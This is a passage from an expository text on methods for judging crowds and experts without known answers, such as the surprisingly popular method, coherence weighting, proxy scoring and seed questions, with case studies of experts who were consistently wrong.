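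On their own, neither the workers' rankings nor their predictions were much better than random orderings, which get three of the six pairs wrong on average. Combining the two gave significantly better rankings. When workers both gave and predicted full rankings, the method recovered the full ranking better than six standard voting rules in every subject, even though those rules used three times as many responses. It also beat all six at finding the top item for countries and films, but not for paintings, the hardest subject.

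Predicting others' answers took workers extra time, but the predictions seem to have improved the results more than extra detail in the votes did. Asking workers for their own top choice and a predicted ranking gave better results than asking for their own ranking and a predicted top choice, and the two formats took about the same amount of time.

Other researchers have used predictions about the group to find out whom to trust. A forecaster who expects most others to disagree presumably thinks they know something that the others don't. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, developed a way to give such hidden experts more influence when nobody has a record of their past accuracy. They also "extremised" the combined forecasts, which means moving them further from 50 per cent. On 500 yes-or-no problems at five levels of difficulty,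 this did significantly better than the existing methods they compared it with. (Marcellin Martinie had also alerted Lee and colleagues to their coding error.)

McCoy pursued the same goal differently, with a statistical model that estimates each judge's expertise from votes and predictions on many questions. One advantage of the original method is that it works on a single question, but most employers have a batch of cases to label, so they lose little by using a model that needs many questions.

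### Language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, argue that the surprisingly popular method should usually do worse than a majority vote when the respondents are language models. They simulated four models that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. The majority answer was right 85.1 per cent of the time, and the surprisingly popular answer was right 79.9 per cent of the time.

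The proposed explanation is that the method corrects biases that people share, and that language models are accurate enough for such biases to matter less. The method then has little to correct and loses some of the benefit of a plain vote.

How they obtained the predictions matters at least as much. They calculated them from how often each pair of models agreed across the whole batch, rather than asking the models how others would answer. If two models agreed on 80 per cent of questions, they treated each as predicting an 80 per cent chance that the other would give the same answer. They also shuffled the order of the answers so that neither position was more likely to be correct.

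With two possible answers, this version of the method is a weighted vote. Each model's vote is weighted by 1 minus its average excess agreement with the other models (the measure from the three-judge calculation). More accurate models agree more with the others, so they get less weight. In the simulation, the weights are 0.88, 0.79, 0.72 and 0.68, in order from the least accurate model to the most accurate.

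Ai and colleagues give an even simpler example, with two models that are always right and two that toss a coin. The method gives the perfect models' votes a weight of 2/3 and the coin-tossers' votes a weight of 1. A quarter of the time, both coin-tossers are wrong and the vote is tied at two each. A majority vote that breaks ties at random would be right in half of these ties, but the method always picks the coin-tossers' wrong answer.

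A person who says "no, but most people will say yes" about Philadelphia gives information about that particular question, which a model's average rate of agreement does not contain. This result therefore counts against calculating predictions from past agreement, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone asked the models to predict one another's answers to each question.

The results on real questions were mixed. Ai and colleagues combined older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 into 16 groups of four. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the method did worse than the majority in all 16 groups. It also did worse in 12 of the 16 at predicting whether mothers in India would listen to a recorded health message. But when the models judged which of two responses was better, the method beat the majority in 15 of the 16 groups. Their theorem doesn't predict these mixed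 results, perhaps because it assumes that the models make their errors independently. The theorem also compares the average size of the correct answer's lead, not how often the correct answer wins.

Weighting models in the opposite way was more reliable. Ai and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy from its agreement with the others and gave more weight to those with higher estimates. This method beat the majority vote in 47 of the 48 comparisons.

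In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested what they call a variant of the method on three more recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, and each gave a probability for every possible mark. The variant chose the mark with the highest average probability. At all three universities, its marks agreed less closely with the human markers' marks than a plain average of the three models' marks did.

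This variant has little in common with the original method, because it doesn't compare votes with predictions about votes. But the study suggests that the original might also have performed poorly. All three models gave weak assignments too many marks and strong ones too few, and they erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of the assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected from independent errors. If all three undervalue an excellent essay for the same reason, there is no better-informed minority for the method to find.

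### When the predictions are worth collecting

The method succeeded most clearly on state capitals and art prices, where common knowledge pushed most people towards the same answer and the judges could tell that it would. In sport, the method has less room to improve on the popular answer, because most of what the public knows about two teams is relevant to who will win, and the rest of the outcome is largely luck.

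An employer can check some of these conditions without an answer key. A small pilot would show whether judges' predictions differ much from an even split. If they don't, the method will nearly always agree with the majority, and the extra question probably wastes the judges' time.

The employer can also compare each surprise with what luck would typically produce in a panel of that size. The 14-point surprise in the Philadelphia example is only slightly larger than luck typically produces with 18 judges, but about three times what luck typically produces with 100. When the surprise is only a point or two, keeping the majority's answer may be safer, as it would have been with the Steelers.

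It is harder to check whether anyone on the panel has better information than the rest. A knowledge quiz may help, since the method did better among people who had passed one, but the quiz has to test the knowledge that the judgments require. The auditors who were new to banking, for example, might have done well on a quiz about manufacturing.

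## Forecasting, where the proxies can be graded later

An employer who can't tell whether anyone on a forecasting panel has better information than the rest may only need to wait. Months later, the outcomes show whether the signals in the panel's answers identified the right people. Forecasting also avoids a weakness of tests on old scans or fingerprints, which are limited to cases whose answers somebody could establish. In a forecasting tournament, almost every question is eventually resolved, including the wicked ones.

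### What the later grade measures

The usual grade is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right is luck, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. The second is the forecaster's own error. Suppose three people forecast a series of events that each have an 80 per cent chance of happening.

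| Forecaster | Probability of the event | Probability that it won't happen | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Wavers | 70% or 90% | 10% or 30% | 0.17 |
| Certain and usually wrong | 0% | 100% | 0.80 |

The forecaster who always says 50 per cent never changes an answer, and their probabilities for an event and its negation always add up to 100 per cent. The wavering forecaster might say 90 per cent for an event and 30 per cent for its negation. A retest or a check for contradictions would therefore rank the wavering forecaster last, although they are the most accurate of the three.

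### Probabilities that contradict one another

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, which require, for instance, that the chances of an event and its negation add up to 100 per cent. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, measure incoherence as the distance between a judge's probabilities and the nearest coherent set. In their example, a person must belong to exactly one of four tribes, and an analyst gives the tribes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The nearest set that adds up to 1 is 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, which lowers each number by 0.05, so the incoherence is √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.10.

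Replacing the analyst's numbers with the nearest coherent ones reduces the sum of the four squared errors by 0.10², or 0.01, whichever tribe is the right one. If it is the first tribe, for example, the sum falls from 0.98 to 0.97. Incoherence, like a changed answer on a retest, therefore proves that the judge has made at least a certain amount of error, but coherent answers prove nothing about the judge's accuracy.

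Mandel and colleagues gave this kind of problem to 50 British intelligence analysts, who learned how common 12 traits were in each tribe and which of those traits a detained man had. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 154 per cent in one group and 177 per cent in the group that had just learned a standard intelligence technique for comparing hypotheses. Across both groups, the average error was 23 percentage points. Adjusting each analyst's numbers to make them coherent cut the error to 15 points, and averaging the adjusted numbers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9.

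Most of this improvement needed no expertise. When the researchers made random numbers coherent, the average error fell by about the same proportion, from 33 points to 21. Averaging also helped the random numbers about as much as it helped the analysts' numbers. But averaging more analysts improved the ranking of the tribes by probability, which it could not do for random numbers, so the analysts did know something.

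Coherence might also show which judges to trust. In the same study, Mandel and colleagues gave each analyst a weight of

e^(−5 × incoherence).

A coherent analyst gets a weight of 1, the analyst in the example gets 0.61, and one who says 50 per cent for every tribe gets 0.08. The weighted average was slightly less accurate than a plain average of the adjusted numbers.

Other studies found larger benefits. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) improved on a plain average by up to 30 per cent by both adjusting and weighting judgments. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) applied similar methods to nearly half a million probability estimates that some 16,000 judges made about the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting judges by their apparent credibility gave significantly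 more accurate results than adjusting the estimates alone.

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the 2013 data to find out when weighting helps. In those experiments, 58 students had judged the probability of four related statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. On the moon landing, for example, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Coherence weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4 per cent, the best result from many combinations of formulas and group sizes. This gain came from weighting alone, because the researchers had already made everyone's answers coherent.

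Weighting helped more when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will say 100 per cent for Armstrong, 0 for Aldrin and 100 for "one or the other", however long the gap. Someone who is guessing would have to remember a number from 60 questions earlier to stay coherent. When the statements come one after another, even someone who is guessing can make the numbers add up if they know that they should. This may be why weighting failed with the intelligence analysts, who gave their four probabilities in a row.

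The students' coherence on other topics was a much weaker guide. Weighting a student's answer about the moon by their coherence on the other 59 topics improved accuracy only slightly, and hardly at all when the related statements were together. Coherence in this task was mostly useful for judging individual answers rather than students. It was more useful for judging people in a second set of experiments, where 2,858 participants calculated probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle. Anyone who understood how to combine the statistics for one question could probably do it for the next.

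Coherence weighting can give too much weight to forecasters who always say 50 per cent. In the turtle experiments, four participants gave that answer to everything, which happened to be coherent. With the heaviest weighting, groups of 100 could be slightly less accurate than groups of 25, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four and give them a large weight. A different check can detect such forecasters. For example, the probabilities that Armstrong was first on the moon and that Aldrin was first should add up to the probability that it was one or the other, so answering 50 per cent to all three is incoherent. But no check of this kind can detect someone who is certain that Aldrin was first, since their answers are as coherent as an expert's.

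People who are generally coherent seem to be better forecasters. Collins and colleagues cite evidence that "superforecasters", the top 2 per cent in a large geopolitical tournament, were more coherent than others. In three further tournaments, reported in 2025, people who did better on a test of probabilistic coherence also made more accurate forecasts. The test predicted their accuracy better than any other psychological or demographic measure the researchers collected.

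### Consistency checks on language models

A language model can answer thousands of related questions in separate sessions, with no memory of its earlier answers, so its answers are easy to test for contradictions. Daniel Paleka and colleagues proposed a set of checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Four of the checks are below, where F(*P*) is the probability the model gives to *P*.

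| Check | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(*P*) + F(not *P*) = 1 | 60% that Brazil will win the World Cup and 60% that it won't |
| Paraphrase | F(*P*) = F(*Q*) if they mean the same | 20% that Brazil will win and 30% that it will become champion |
| Consequence | F(*P*) ≤ F(*Q*) if *P* implies *Q* | 20% that Brazil will win and 15% that it will reach the final |
| And-or | F(*P*) + F(*Q*) = F(*P* or *Q*) + F(*P* and *Q*) | 30% each for Brazil and France to reach the final, 50% for at least one and 20% for both |

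To put different violations on one scale, the researchers calculated how much a trader could earn by betting against the model. Suppose the model would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Brazil wins, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if Brazil doesn't. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens.

Once the outcomes were known, the more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. This makes consistency checks useful for questions that will stay open for years, and the researchers published a set of questions that won't resolve until 2028. However, the correlation may arise because stronger models are better at both logic and forecasting. It doesn't show that the checks can separate two equally capable models or pick out a model's worst forecasts.

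A model that always said 50 per cent would pass all four checks in the table, but it would fail a check on conditional probabilities. The chance that two events both happen should equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. For this model that would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the model would say 0.5. A model that forecast coherently from false beliefs about the world, however, would pass all five checks.

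### Scoring forecasters against the crowd

An intelligence agency can't wait years for forecasts to resolve before deciding whom to hire, and forecasts of who will win each US state in a presidential election all resolve on the same day. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) therefore score forecasters immediately by replacing the outcome in the Brier score with an estimate based on everyone's forecasts.

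This works if the estimate is right on average. Suppose the true probability of an event is *q* and the crowd's estimate varies around *q* with some variance. A forecaster who says *p* then has an expected squared distance from the estimate of

(*p* − *q*)² + variance of the estimate.

The variance is the same for every forecaster, so ranking them by this distance gives, on average, the same order as ranking them by their real errors. If the crowd's estimate has a bias, the forecasters who share it will look more accurate than they are.

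Witkowski and colleagues didn't use the plain average of the forecasts, because it tends to be too cautious. They explain this with a coin that is equally likely to land heads 80 per cent of the time or 20 per cent of the time. Two people each toss it once in private and see heads, so each forecasts a 68 per cent chance of heads on the next toss. But someone who knew about both tosses would say 76 per cent. The researchers therefore extremised the average *m*, using the formula

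*m*² / (*m*² + (1 − *m*)²),

which turns an average of 70 per cent into about 84. The right amount of extremising depends on how much of the forecasters' information overlaps. If both people had watched the same toss, 68 per cent would have been correct.

They tested the method on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community. They took 210 pairs of forecasters with at least 60 questions in common, and used up to 30 questions to predict which forecaster in each pair would do better on another 30. When they used all 30, scores against the crowd identified the better forecaster an estimated 73 per cent of the time.

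Scores against real outcomes favoured the better forecaster only 82 per cent of the time, because outcomes also depend on luck. The researchers estimated this figure from how often two separate sets of 30 outcomes favoured the same forecaster, which was 71 per cent of the time. If each set has a chance *c* of favouring the better forecaster, then *c*² + (1 − *c*)² = 0.71, which makes *c* 0.82 if it is above one half. With four questions or fewer, scores against the crowd did slightly better than scores against real outcomes, presumably because the crowd's estimates vary less than the outcomes do.

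Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, report that past accuracy is the best predictor of a forecaster's future accuracy. But scoring forecasters against the crowd can work nearly as well when the aim is to weight forecasts on questions that are still open. In the data of Witkowski and colleagues, scoring two forecasters against the crowd on 30 open questions predicted who would do better on those same questions 71 per cent of the time. The two forecasters' accuracy on 30 other questions, with known outcomes, was no better a predictor.

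### Keeping the forecasters who score well

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested whether scoring forecasters by how well their answers relate to other people's improves the final forecast. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of roughly the top 10 per cent of forecasters, with a minimum of ten people. They tried five scores, most of them designed for paying judges when nobody knows the answers.

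One of these, the peer truth serum, gives more credit for matching a peer on a rare answer. For yes-or-no answers, the score is

share where both say yes / overall share of yes + share where both say no / overall share of no.

Suppose 80 per cent of answers are "no". A judge who always agrees with a typical peer scores 0.2/0.2 + 0.8/0.8 = 2. A judge who always says "no" scores 0 + 0.8/0.8 = 1. A judge who says "yes" at random a fifth of the time also scores 1 (0.04/0.2 + 0.64/0.8). Under percentage agreement, the judge who always says "no" would score 80 per cent.

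The researchers used 14 sets of judgments. Seven came from forecasting tournaments, and the other seven came from Prelec and colleagues' tests of the surprisingly popular method, which covered state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and artworks. The table shows average Brier scores for the method that did best overall of the five. Wang and colleagues double the Brier score, so the figures here are half of theirs.

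| Judgments | Plain average of everyone | Average of the selected judges |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4 datasets) | 0.081 | 0.041 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3 datasets) | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| Capitals, trivia, lesions and art (7 datasets) | 0.205 | 0.160 |
| All 14 | 0.145 | 0.111 |

Choosing forecasters by any of the five scores reduced the average error by 21 to 24 per cent. In one Good Judgment dataset, this worked as well as choosing them by their real Brier scores. The method helped little in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, probably because people there had made fewer forecasts, which left less evidence about each of them.

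Selection made accuracy worse in one of the two groups that judged artworks, raising the Brier score from 0.237 to 0.268, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent. The art judges mostly expected low prices, so those who agreed most with the others may have relied most on that expectation.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of the surprisingly popular method that produces probabilities. On the seven datasets that included predictions of other people's answers, its average score was 0.211, slightly worse than plain averaging. So when judges answer a batch of questions, comparing their answers across the batch may be more useful than asking them to predict one another's answers. The researchers warn against relying on such comparisons when forecasters have discussed the questions or are machines trained on similar data with similar methods.

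### Weighting experts by seed questions

A few known answers can reveal biases that the whole crowd shares. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, from the 1980s, uses gold items to weight experts' judgments on questions such as how likely a dam is to fail. These gold items, which Cooke calls seed or calibration questions, come from the experts' own field, and the researchers know the answers or soon will.

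For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers: a low one that the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high one that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, then out of 20 seed questions, about one true value should fall below the low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above the high number.

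The model gives each expert two scores:

1. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by luck, do at least as badly. An expert whose true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1. An overconfident expert whose true values fall 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001.
2. Information is how narrow the expert's ranges are. An expert who gave enormous ranges, the equivalent of always saying 50 per cent, would have a low score.

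An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a chosen cut-off. In practice, accuracy affects the weight much more than information does, because accuracy can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while information usually differs by a factor of a few. The overconfident expert would have almost no influence, no matter how confident they were or how well they agreed with the rest of the panel.

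The obvious alternative is to weight everyone equally, and researchers have argued for years over which is better. Performance weights nearly always do better on the seed questions used to set them, so a fair test needs separate questions. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, predicted it using weights set on the rest, and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke objected that this test was biased. Leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who got it badly wrong, and the test then uses those weights to predict that question.

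In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies, using 80 per cent of the seed questions to set performance weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on an index that multiplies statistical accuracy by information. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand.

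But the advantage came from narrower ranges. On the questions left out, performance weighting had about twice the information of equal weighting but only about three-quarters of its statistical accuracy. Someone who needs a range narrow enough to be useful would probably prefer performance weights, but a dam designer might prefer the wider ranges from equal weights, because an unexpectedly extreme value could be a disaster.

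Weights from seed questions are also quite noisy, because most panels answer few of them. Forty-nine studies with 526 experts used 580 seed questions, or about 12 per study. An expert whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth 90 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance of missing three or more out of 12. An expert whose ranges contain it only 70 per cent of the time has an 8 per cent chance of missing at most one, and so of looking better than the first expert.

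### How many gold items are enough

The same arithmetic applies to an annotator's labels. If her true accuracy is *p* and she labels *n* gold items chosen at random, her measured accuracy will be within about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of the truth 95 per cent of the time. With an accuracy of 80 per cent and 100 gold items, this is 1.96 × 0.04, or about 8 percentage points. Comparing two annotators is harder, because both measurements contain luck. The table assumes that both are about 80 per cent accurate and label separate gold items.

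| Gold items per annotator | Margin for one annotator's accuracy | Margin for the difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | ±22 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±11 points |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±6 points |
| 1,600 | ±2 points | ±3 points |

A hundred gold items are therefore more than enough to catch an annotator who guesses, but too few to tell an annotator who is 80 per cent accurate from one who is 85 per cent accurate. Even a handful can be useful alongside other signals, for instance to choose between the two solutions of the three-judge calculation.

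Measuring accuracy on rare cases takes a far larger sample. If one woman in 200 has cancer, 100 mammograms chosen at random will probably include no cancers, so they can't be used to measure what share of cancers a radiologist catches. Measuring that share to within 8 percentage points would take 100 cancers, or about 20,000 random mammograms. Test designers usually add extra scans with cancer instead, but radiologists who notice how common cancer is in the test may read the scans differently.

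More gold items don't help if they leave out wicked cases. Employers often choose cases on which experts agreed, which tends to exclude the wicked ones. Suppose an annotator is right on 90 per cent of kind cases and 20 per cent of wicked ones, and a tenth of the real work is wicked. Her true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83 per cent. A test with 1,000 kind gold items would estimate it at 90 per cent, with a margin of error of only 2 points, so the employer would be confident in the wrong figure.

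The safest approach is to draw cases at random from the real work and pay to establish the answers, for example with a biopsy or a long follow-up. Forecasters get something similar for free when their questions resolve. But questions that resolve soon may not resemble the ones that matter. Someone who is good at forecasting next month's inflation may know little about whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030. A good record on inflation is evidence about the Mars forecast only to the extent that both need the same knowledge and skills.

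## Experts who were consistently wrong

The outcome of a forecast becomes known even if nobody doubts the forecaster, but in most professions nobody learns whether a judgment was right unless someone sets out to check. Several such checks have found that practitioners had agreed with one another for years and were wrong.

### Suspicious eyes

In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws several people, and a clinical psychologist looks in the drawings for signs of the patient's personality and symptoms. In 1967 Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which signs they relied on. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) reports that 91 per cent said unusual eyes indicate suspiciousness, and 82 per cent said a large or emphasised head indicates intelligence. The test's manuals listed much the same signs, yet many earlier studies had looked for these relationships and not found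 them.

The Chapmans' survey asked about general rules, so it measured peer agreement but not self-consistency. To find out where the agreement came from, they showed students drawings, each paired with two statements about the man who had supposedly drawn it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. Every statement appeared equally often with every drawing, so no feature of the drawings was correlated with any statement. The students still reported that suspicious men drew unusual eyes and that men worried about their manliness drew broad shoulders, just as the clinicians had.

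The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation. People report a relationship between two things that are unrelated, less closely related than they think, or related in the opposite direction. A made-up group of 100 patients shows how it can arise.

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Drew unusual eyes | 20 | 30 |
| Drew ordinary eyes | 20 | 30 |

Half of the suspicious patients drew unusual eyes, and so did half of the others, so unusual eyes don't indicate suspiciousness. But a clinician who thinks back over these patients can recall 20 suspicious ones who drew unusual eyes. Watts and colleagues report that people rely mostly on cases in which both things occur and neglect those in which only one or neither does. People also associate eyes with watchfulness, so clinicians and students probably looked for the same combination and remembered it when they found it.

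Training doesn't seem to remove the illusion. In 1976 Dowling and Graham tested this with the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. They paired the names of its scales with ten descriptions of behaviour, so that no description went with one scale more than another. Undergraduates saw a relationship for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw one for nine.

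### Character from handwriting

Graphologists infer personality from handwriting, and some employers have used them to choose staff. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) cites estimates ranging from 38 to 93 per cent for the share of French organisations that did so. It also gives the main averages from Geoffrey Dean's 1992 review of more than 200 studies.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
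|---|---|
| Two judges' measurements of objective features, such as slant | 0.85 |
| Two judges' ratings of subjective features, such as rhythm | 0.60 |
| Two graphologists' interpretations | 0.42 |
| Two untrained people's interpretations | 0.30 |
| Interpretations and the writers' actual personalities | 0.12 |

The last figure may be too high, because some of the studies behind it had weak methods. Even if it is right, Hogarth's formula implies that averaging the interpretations of infinitely many graphologists would raise their validity only from 0.12 to 0.12/√0.42, or about 0.19. Two such panels would agree perfectly, but their readings would account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in personality.

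In a 1988 study by Bayne and O'Neill, graphologists judged people's Myers-Briggs personality types from their handwriting. The graphologists were highly confident, but none of them predicted the types accurately.

*The predictive validity of graphological inferences* (Neter and Ben-Shakhar, 1989) combined 17 studies that tested whether graphologists can predict job performance from handwriting. In these studies, 63 graphologists and other evaluators assessed 1,223 pieces of handwriting. When the content of the writing differed between applicants, the graphologists' validity was between 0.15 and 0.18, and psychologists who knew no graphology did better. In the few studies where everyone wrote the same text, the graphologists' validity was close to zero. Their limited accuracy therefore probably came from the content of the writing rather than the handwriting.

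King and Koehler tested whether graphology's rules could be illusory correlations too. They asked students to copy a recipe by hand, then randomly paired 40 samples with invented personality profiles. People who knew nothing about graphology studied the pairs and reported many of the relationships that graphologists claim, such as that large handwriting goes with egotism and small handwriting with modesty.

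In a second experiment, King and Koehler built correlations of 0.98 between handwriting features and personality traits into the samples. For some participants the large handwriting belonged to egotists, and for others to modest people. The participants' judgments still leaned towards the graphologists' claims, even after allowing for the correlations in the samples. King and Koehler attribute this to language, since large handwriting sounds like a large ego and a regular rhythm sounds reliable. Two graphologists can therefore agree because they share the same verbal associations.

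### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

Heart attack survivors who have extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, write that doctors often prescribed such drugs. This is evidence of a shared practice, but not of how many doctors agreed with it or how sure they were. Nobody yet knew whether the treatment reduced the risk of death, as the researchers who tested it acknowledged in their *Preliminary report* (1989).

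Their experiment, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, gives the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 per cent). In the early results, deaths from abnormal heart rhythms were 3.6 times as common on the drugs as on a placebo. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call this especially surprising because the patients were at only moderate risk of such deaths. The researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial early too, partly because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug.

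Doctors could easily have missed this harm in their own practice. According to a summary of the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the researchers randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress. A doctor who checked such patients' heart traces would have seen the treatment apparently working. At the trial's rates, a doctor with 50 of these patients on the drugs for ten months could expect about four deaths, compared with about two without the drugs. But heart attack survivors sometimes die anyway, and a doctor who treated every patient had no untreated patients to compare them with.

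Unlike oddly drawn eyes, irregular heartbeats are a sign of danger. The mistake was to assume that getting rid of them would remove the danger.

### Fingerprint errors on a second look

Fingerprint examiners are much more accurate than graphologists, and researchers have retested the examiners on their mistakes. In a false identification, an examiner matches prints from different fingers, which could help convict an innocent person. In a false exclusion, the examiner misses a real match.

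When Ulery and colleagues retested examiners, the examiners repeated 30.1 per cent of their false exclusions, while only 3.0 per cent of their other decisions on matching pairs became false exclusions. Examiners were therefore about ten times as likely to make a false exclusion if they had already made one on the same pair, so these errors were not just random slips.

Examiners made false exclusions on about 6 per cent of matching pairs in general. After one examiner had made this error on a pair, the estimated chance that a different examiner would repeat it was 19 per cent, about 13 percentage points higher. For the same examiner, the chance rose by about 24 points. It seems that roughly half of the recurrence came from prints that would also have misled other people, and the rest from the examiner's own habits.

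The examiners also rated how difficult they found each comparison, which is the closest thing to a confidence rating in this study. They repeated 92 per cent of the identifications they found easy or moderate, but only 69 per cent of those they found difficult. However, the difficulty ratings did not predict which false exclusions examiners would repeat, so they would not have helped a laboratory find these repeated errors.

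Examiners made only six false identifications in the whole study, and no two examiners made the same one. When Ulery and colleagues retested four of these errors, the examiners repeated none. With only four retests, though, there would still be a 6 per cent chance of seeing no repeats even if such errors recurred half the time.

Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, found the opposite pattern.

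| Errors the same examiner repeated | Ulery and colleagues | Pacheco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False identifications | 0 of 4 | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| False exclusions | 68 of 226 (30%) | 6 of 87 (7%) |

The difference in false exclusions probably arose because the second task in the Miami-Dade study was easier. Examiners first compared each print with the finger and palm prints of three people. On the retest, they compared it only with those of the person who had left the print. Ulery and colleagues showed their examiners the same pair of prints both times.

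The false identifications are harder to explain. Pacheco and colleagues think many of them were clerical errors, such as writing down the wrong source, but could not be certain. Clerical errors would fit with the correct source being among the prints provided in 39 of the 42 cases. But such errors should rarely recur, and examiners repeated 5 of the 16.

Checks by other people gave more consistent results. When Pacheco and colleagues sent false identifications to a second examiner for an ordinary check, none of the 15 decisions endorsed the error. When the second examiner also saw that two others had already reached a conclusion, 3 of 85 decisions did. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a larger test of 156 examiners, in which one person made most of the false identifications. Other examiners reproduced none of the false identifications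 but 15 per cent of the false exclusions. A second examiner therefore seems to be a good safeguard against false identifications and a weaker one against missed matches.

One possible reason is that a single difference between two prints can justify an exclusion, whereas an identification requires many features to agree. A smudge that looks like a real difference to one examiner will look like one to the next.

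### How shared errors survive

The students and the untrained handwriting judges show that people can rely on the same misleading cues without shared training. Training can strengthen the agreement, since graphologists agree with one another somewhat more than untrained people do, but this has not made them useful at predicting job performance.

Experience should correct such errors if practitioners find out when they are wrong, but they often see only part of the evidence. Suppose 70 per cent of applicants would do well in a job, and a graphologist approves half of them by a method unrelated to performance. An employer who hires only the approved applicants will find that 70 per cent of them do well, which looks like a good record. The employer never learns that the rejected applicants would have done just as well.

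Judges can also create the evidence that seems to prove them right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. To confirm his suspicions, he examined their tongues with his fingers, but he did not wash his hands between patients and so infected many of them himself.

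Even clear feedback may not reduce confidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed the assessments had almost no validity, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein, like Koriat, think confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, not on its quality.

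Professions also tend to choose their own experts. Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders make decisions, belongs to a research tradition that usually identifies experts by asking their colleagues. This can work well for firefighters, who can compare how far fires spread under different captains. Graphologists can't see a personality in the same way, so they can judge a colleague by little except whether the colleague's readings resemble their own. A newcomer who ignored the accepted signs would look incompetent, even if right to ignore them.

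### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman made his name by documenting errors of judgment, and Klein by documenting the skill of experienced professionals. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but settled on two conditions:

1. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that really do go with the thing the expert is judging.
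2. The expert must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in intensive care for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular babies identified the cues they were using. Some cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

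An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but good play still improves their chances, so they can learn to play better. Stock picking lacks this regularity because if public information could predict that a share would rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price.

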